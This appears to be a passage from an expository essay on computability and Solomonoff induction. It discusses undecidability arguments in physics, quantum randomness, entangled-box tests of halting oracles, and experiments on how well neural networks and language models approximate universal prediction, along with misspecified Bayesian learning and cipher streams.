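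Robert Geroch and James Hartle suggested in 1986 how a theory might predict an uncomputable number that we could measure. In one approach to quantum gravity, the expected result of a measurement is a sum over all possible shapes of spacetime. Calculating this sum seems to require deciding whether two descriptions give the same four-dimensional shape, which no program can do in every case. They acknowledged that the theory was not developed enough to define the sum.

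If a repeatable measurement had an uncomputable probability, its results would follow no computable measure, so realizability would fail for the Solomonoff prior. But the prior would still predict the results well, as it does for a coin with bias Omega.

### What finiteness guarantees

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that every undecidable problem contains a hidden infinity, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision. They regard undecidability as a property of our idealised models, not of the physical systems.

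A program can simulate a finite region for a finite time to any finite accuracy if it has the law, the initial state and any outside influences to enough digits. For a quantum system, it stores the wave function as a list of numbers and updates the list in small time steps, which it can shorten until the error is acceptable. For 300 particles with two states each, the list has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, entries. This is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the result is still computable in principle.

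However, finiteness alone guarantees very little, because a program with a stored table of answers can handle any finite set of questions. The Solomonoff prior formally includes laws that take $10^{90}$ bits to write down, but if such a law is the true one, the convergence guarantee allows so many errors that it is useless. A forecaster needs the laws of physics to be short, and the success of physics so far is better evidence that they are than any bound on the information in a region.

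### Incompleteness and the simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue from mathematical logic that the universe can't be purely algorithmic:

1. A computable theory of quantum gravity would consist of finitely many axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences.
2. Such a theory would include arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements in its language would then have no proof. Tarski's theorem on truth and Chaitin's theorem on complexity set further limits.
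3. The unprovable truths correspond to physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of a black hole.
4. A complete theory therefore needs a "truth predicate" that certifies these facts by non-algorithmic means.
5. A simulation can only carry out algorithms, so our universe is not a simulation.

Step 3 is unsupported, and the conclusion would not follow even if it were true. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that the argument confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. The Game of Life can contain a universal computer, so no program can answer every question about how its patterns develop. A laptop can still run it, because each step only requires applying the rule to each cell. Commenters in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) made the same objection, and the blog Skeptophilia notes that nobody has yet shown the universe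 to be non-algorithmic.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Turing machine that lists everything the usual axioms of set theory can prove and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. A universe consisting only of this machine would then contain a truth that set theory cannot prove, but it would still be computable.

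Faizal and colleagues also cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and similar theorems as empirical support. But these theorems are about infinite models, and no experiment has found a physical process that settles an undecidable question. Refuting computable physics would require a process whose next step depends on the answer to such a question.

### Quantum randomness

Under quantum mechanics, uncomputable data are common. If a photon is polarised at an angle θ to a filter, it passes with probability $\cos^2\theta$, which is 3/4 at 30 degrees. An endless run of such photons behaves like tosses of a biased coin. With probability 1 the sequence of outcomes is uncomputable, but the law that gives their probabilities is simple and computable, so the Solomonoff prior can learn it. Özkural makes the same distinction for quantum systems in general. Their wave functions change by a deterministic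 rule, and chance enters only when someone measures them.

Some physicists suspect that hidden facts determine the outcomes. Experiments with entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked at a distance, limit what those facts could be. In a standard test, two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. If both receive a 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, but about 85% of the time by measuring entangled particles.

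If a deterministic rule produced the 85%, at least one player's answer would have to depend on the bit that the other player received. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report a 2017 theorem that such a rule must be uncomputable if the players can't use it to send messages. If the rule were computable, the players could work out its program from past results, given some limit on its running time, and then infer the distant bit from the answers. Since relativity forbids messages faster than light, anyone who believes that a hidden rule fixes each outcome has a reason to think the rule is uncomputable. The rule would make no difference to a forecaster who sees only the results, because quantum mechanics gives the results the same computable probabilities with or without the rule.

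### Testing an oracle with entangled boxes

Games of this kind can also test claims about computation. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* = RE, meaning that two classes of problems are the same. RE contains the problems, such as the halting problem, for which a program can confirm every "yes" answer. MIP\* contains the problems for which a tester with limited time can confirm every "yes" by questioning two powerful players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate. For every program p, the tester can therefore quickly construct a game that the players can win every time if p halts, and at most half the time if it doesn't.

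Suppose the aliens who sell halting oracles deliver two boxes, kept too far apart to exchange signals during a round. The boxes output that p halts, and we play the game for p 20 times. If p does not halt, their chance of winning every round is less than one in a million. We never have to run p, which might take longer than the age of the universe. Interactive tests with a single box cannot check answers to the halting problem in this way.

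The theorem does not provide a test for oracles, though. It lets the boxes prove that a program p halts, but it gives them no way to prove that a program never halts, which is the kind of oracle answer that no ordinary computer can replace. The boxes could also pass without an oracle, because if p halts, an ordinary computer can discover this by running it and then calculate how to win. Passing would therefore show at most that the boxes are enormously fast.

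The limit of one half also assumes that the boxes obey quantum mechanics. Aliens with access to unknown uncomputable physics might link their boxes in ways that quantum mechanics does not allow, and such boxes could win when p never halts. Noise is another difficulty because it can prevent these games from encoding the halting problem. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues cite a 2023 result that estimating the players' best chance of winning is computable when they share any number of copies of an entangled state, each with a fixed amount of noise.

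### What finite data leave open

*Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* says that its narrow version of the physical thesis would be refuted by a reproducible experiment that turns inputs into outputs in a way that systematically exceeds all Turing computation. But no finite number of trials can establish this, since some program can produce any given finite record. A finite record can't prove that nature is computable either, because it is also the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences.

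The best evidence for an uncomputable world would be a theory that predicted one and had succeeded in many other tests. Even then, a computable theory could fit the same data. Suppose the successful theory contained the uncomputable number Omega as a constant of nature. Another theory could use only Omega's first 100 binary digits, and the two constants would differ by less than $10^{-30}$. If a later experiment were accurate enough to tell them apart, a third theory could use 200 digits. Some computable theory would always fit the data as well as the theory with Omega, and scientists would probably prefer whichever explained the data more simply. A reasoner using the Solomonoff prior could never come to prefer the theory with Omega, whatever the evidence, because the prior gives that theory no weight.

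## Experiments with trained models and misspecified learners

Neural networks are ordinary programs trained on finite data, so none can be the Solomonoff prior M. Experiments can still measure how much of M's behaviour a practical predictor reproduces, and what happens to a learner when none of its hypotheses is true. The failures found so far all occur in computable worlds and come from limits on time, data and hypotheses.

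### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to predict as M does. Their method relies on the fact that if each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from a list, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often each is drawn. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, that mixture is M. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore make M's forecasts without searching through programs.

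Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions. The programs have to stop in practice, so each ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. Every source was therefore computable and fast. The researchers compared five types of network in three sizes, including Transformers (the type behind today's language models) and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and keep a memory. The largest Transformer had only six layers. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences at a time, or 64 million sequences in all.

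They also trained networks on two other kinds of data:

| Training and test data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bits whose probabilities depend on up to 24 earlier bits | The optimal mixture, which a program can calculate | The largest Transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 tasks, such as reversing strings and multiplying binary numbers | The other networks | The largest Transformer does best |
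| Output of random programs | An upper bound on M's loss | All the networks beat the bound |

The first result comes closest to a test with an uncomputable law. Like Laplace's rule, the optimal mixture averages over all real-valued probabilities, most of which are uncomputable. The computer that generated the data had to round these probabilities, but over 256 bits the rounding makes no practical difference.

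The third result is weaker than it looks. The bound is the length in bits of the program that generated the sequence, excluding instructions that do nothing. M's actual loss can be much lower, because many other programs may print the same sequence. Most of the sequences were also very regular, and only about one program in 5,000 produced an irregular one. The researchers later raised this share to 2.5% by sampling programs differently, but the published networks were not trained on the new data.

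Transformers trained only on random programs did slightly better on the 15 tasks than random guessing, so they had learned something general. But when the researchers tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th symbol, often becoming ten times worse than those of the other networks. M's guarantees, by contrast, cover sequences of any length.

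### Small average errors and large rare ones

A trained network only comes close to the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what this costs. Suppose a predictor's average loss over all sources is g bits above that of the ideal mixture. In a world whose law has weight w in the mixture, its total excess loss, compared with someone who knows the law, is at most

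$$1.6\Big(\log_2\frac1w+\frac gw\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

For a law with weight $2^{-20}$, the ideal mixture's excess loss is at most 20 bits, but with a gap of only g = 0.01 the bound for the approximation is over 16,000.

Li and Teng use a simple construction to prove that such large losses can occur. An approximation can copy the mixture everywhere except after one string, to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$. After that string, it forecasts 1/2 for each of the next 10,000 digits. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss on average, and only about one sequence in a million begins with the string, so the overall average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But in a deterministic world that begins with this string, the approximation loses 10,000 bits on digits that the ideal mixture may predict almost perfectly. For M, the extra loss can grow exponentially with the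 length of the world's shortest program.

The average over worlds hides this. If each world appears as often as it did in training, the expected extra error is only of order g. If some worlds become up to C times as common, the bound grows roughly in proportion to C, so developers have a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. An approximation trained to fit the average, unlike the exact mixture, may fall very far behind a rival on the list, even if every source is a short program.

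### Whether language models approximate M

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary language model training already approximates M. A model that gives a text x probability p can compress it to about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A program that contains the model and the compressed text can then print x, so it contributes to M(x). As training lowers the model's loss, the compressed text gets shorter and this contribution grows. Wan and Mei conclude that training brings the model's implied prior closer to M.

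But the argument only gives a lower bound on M(x). It shows that M predicts about as well as the model or better, which the regret guarantee already shows. It gives no reason to think that the model predicts about as well as M, and the bound can rise throughout training while staying far below M(x). The construction also builds the trained weights into the universal machine, so their length doesn't count. As Sterkenburg's earlier objection implies, one could do the same for any computable predictor.

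Wan and Mei also ran experiments on text classification. Giving a model examples it had been unsure about helped more than giving it examples it had been confident about. The same choice of examples would follow from many theories of learning, so the result is weak evidence for a link with M.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, take the opposite view, test it, and advocate methods that search explicitly for programs. Their test replaces M with a mixture of 177,591 simple rules for sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, which is small enough to calculate. The rule "repeat 01 forever" takes about 6 bits to describe, and the most complex rules take about 20.

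They then added a simple statistical forecaster, a close relative of Laplace's rule, to the mixture with a weight of 0.1. The regret guarantee ensures that the mixture can never fall more than $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits behind this forecaster. The largest deficit they measured was 3.316 bits. A neural network trained on sequences from the same rules fell 112 bits behind and was still losing about 5 bits per digit.

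Zenil and colleagues gave the same test to 26 versions of openly available language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. On each model's worst sequence, the best model trailed the simple forecaster by 4.5 bits after 24 digits, the median model by 36.5 bits and the worst by 128 bits. Pure guessing loses 38 bits in total on 24 such digits.

The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on the choice of 0.1 as the forecaster's weight. A mixture that gave the forecaster a weight of $2^{-13}$ could fall 13 bits behind, so a better test is whether the deficit stops growing. Over 256 digits, the deficits of the three models closest to the threshold levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture's would, while three other models kept falling further behind.

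The way the researchers read the models also matters, because they considered only the probabilities of the three digits and discarded the rest, which for one model was up to 83% of the total. Larger models seemed to favour simple rules more in one family, but the trend went the other way in another. Most of the first trend disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit. They concluded that they had found no reliable effect of size. Their results don't rule out that models have learned something like a mixture over programs, but they do show that a low training loss doesn't imply M's regret guarantee. This matters for the question of computability because the regret guarantee is the one that would still hold in an uncomputable world.

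A smaller experiment by Zenil and colleagues illustrates the value of having the truth among a learner's hypotheses. They chose 48 rules from a list of 11,250, showed each learner the first 16 bits of a rule's output and asked it to predict the next 64. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. A mixture that gave equal weight to every listed rule consistent with the 16 bits got 75%. The comparison favours the mixture because its list included the true rule from the start. Accuracy fell to 65% when shorter programs got more weight, as in M, so in this test the list helped more than the preference for simplicity.

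### Simplicity in networks

That preference may still explain part of why networks work. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn a function from seven yes-or-no values to a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. The networks were trained on the right answers for 64 inputs and had to predict the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 known answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the rest.

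Networks with random weights are far more likely to compute a function if a standard compression program can shorten its list of 128 outputs. To test whether this bias causes trained networks to predict well, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The networks still learned the 64 training outputs perfectly, but they predicted the rest much less accurately when the true function was simple. The weakened bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough for good predictions because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. When the true function was very complex, networks predicted badly with either the original or the weakened bias.

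Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since both keep every hypothesis and strongly favour simple ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but doubts that M adds anything to the explanation. The experiment found a preference for functions that one family of compression programs can shorten, whereas M's distinctive guarantee comes from dominating every computable alternative, which no real network does. He would rather ask which kinds of data this preference suits.

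### Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Trained networks are hard to analyse because nobody can list their hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran controlled simulations of a Bayesian learner with a known list of hypotheses that left out the true one. The learner used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers plus random noise. Under every hypothesis, the noise had the same typical size everywhere, but in the simulated data the size varied.

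Normally, a Bayesian learner with enough data settles on a model no more complicated than necessary. Here, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables as the data grew, so more data did not correct the mistake. The problem appeared both when the learner chose or averaged among models of different sizes and when it used a single large model with a prior that favoured small coefficients. The learner failed even though the true law was computable, since it was a short program in a computer simulation.

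The repair reduces the influence of the data. Grünwald and van Ommen raised each hypothesis's likelihood, the probability it gave to the data, to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$\text{new weight}\ \propto\ \text{prior weight}\times(\text{likelihood})^{\eta}.$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller η gives each observation less weight. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It tends to pick a small value when the ordinary posterior remains spread over hypotheses that make different predictions. They describe its results on their data as quite encouraging.

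The reasoner who considers only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 typically reaches odds of about $2^{80}$ in favour of one of them after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Setting η = 0.01 reduces these odds to $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7 to 1. If they favour 2/3, the forecast for heads is about 0.55 instead of 0.67, much closer to the true 0.5.

The repair has a price, because if one of the two biases were correct, the reasoner would need a hundred times as many tosses to reach the same confidence. A fixed η also only delays the trouble. After 100 million tosses of the fair coin, the typical odds are back at about $2^{80}$, so η has to keep falling as data accumulate. (Infra-Bayesianism changes the hypotheses instead, so that they need not describe the whole truth.)

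### A computable stream that nobody knows how to predict

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that M's predictions would converge even if an adversary had chosen the program that generates the data to make prediction hard. A stream cipher is a real example of such a program. It turns a short secret key into a long sequence of bits that should look random to anyone without the key.

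Suppose the key has 128 bits and the program for the cipher takes 8,000. A program of 8,128 bits can print the whole stream, so by the regret guarantee M loses at most about 8,128 bits in total. Guessing loses a million bits over a million digits. M stops making large errors after a small part of the stream and predicts nearly all the rest.

No publicly known practical method does noticeably better than guessing against a good modern cipher. Trying all of the roughly $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys would take about ten trillion years on a machine that checked $10^{18}$ keys per second. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. A fast general method for solving problems whose solutions can be checked quickly would find the key, since a key can be checked quickly against the first few hundred bits of the stream.

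Restricting the hypotheses to fast programs, or penalising slow ones as the speed prior does, wouldn't solve the problem, because the cipher program with the right key is short and very fast. Finding it among all the other programs is the slow part. Training a network on streams made with other keys probably wouldn't help either, because if the cipher is good, those streams contain no useful information about the new key.

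The table compares this stream with two uncomputable sources. It gives the extra loss over a million digits compared with someone who knows the law, including any key:

| Source | Computable law? | M's extra loss | Best known practical predictor's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with an uncomputable bias near 1/2 | No | About 9 bits, plus a constant | About 9 bits |
| Cipher stream with an unknown key | Yes | At most about 8,000 bits | About 1 million bits |
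| Digits of Chaitin's Omega | No | About 1 million bits | About 1 million bits |

A practical predictor handles the uncomputable coin easily, but the computable cipher is as hard for it to predict as Omega. Limits on computing time therefore matter long before uncomputability does.

None of these experiments puts a learner in an uncomputable world, and no finite data set could, as with the evidence from physics. Experimenters can leave the truth out of a learner's hypotheses, as Grünwald and van Ommen did, but the resulting failure doesn't depend on whether the truth is computable.
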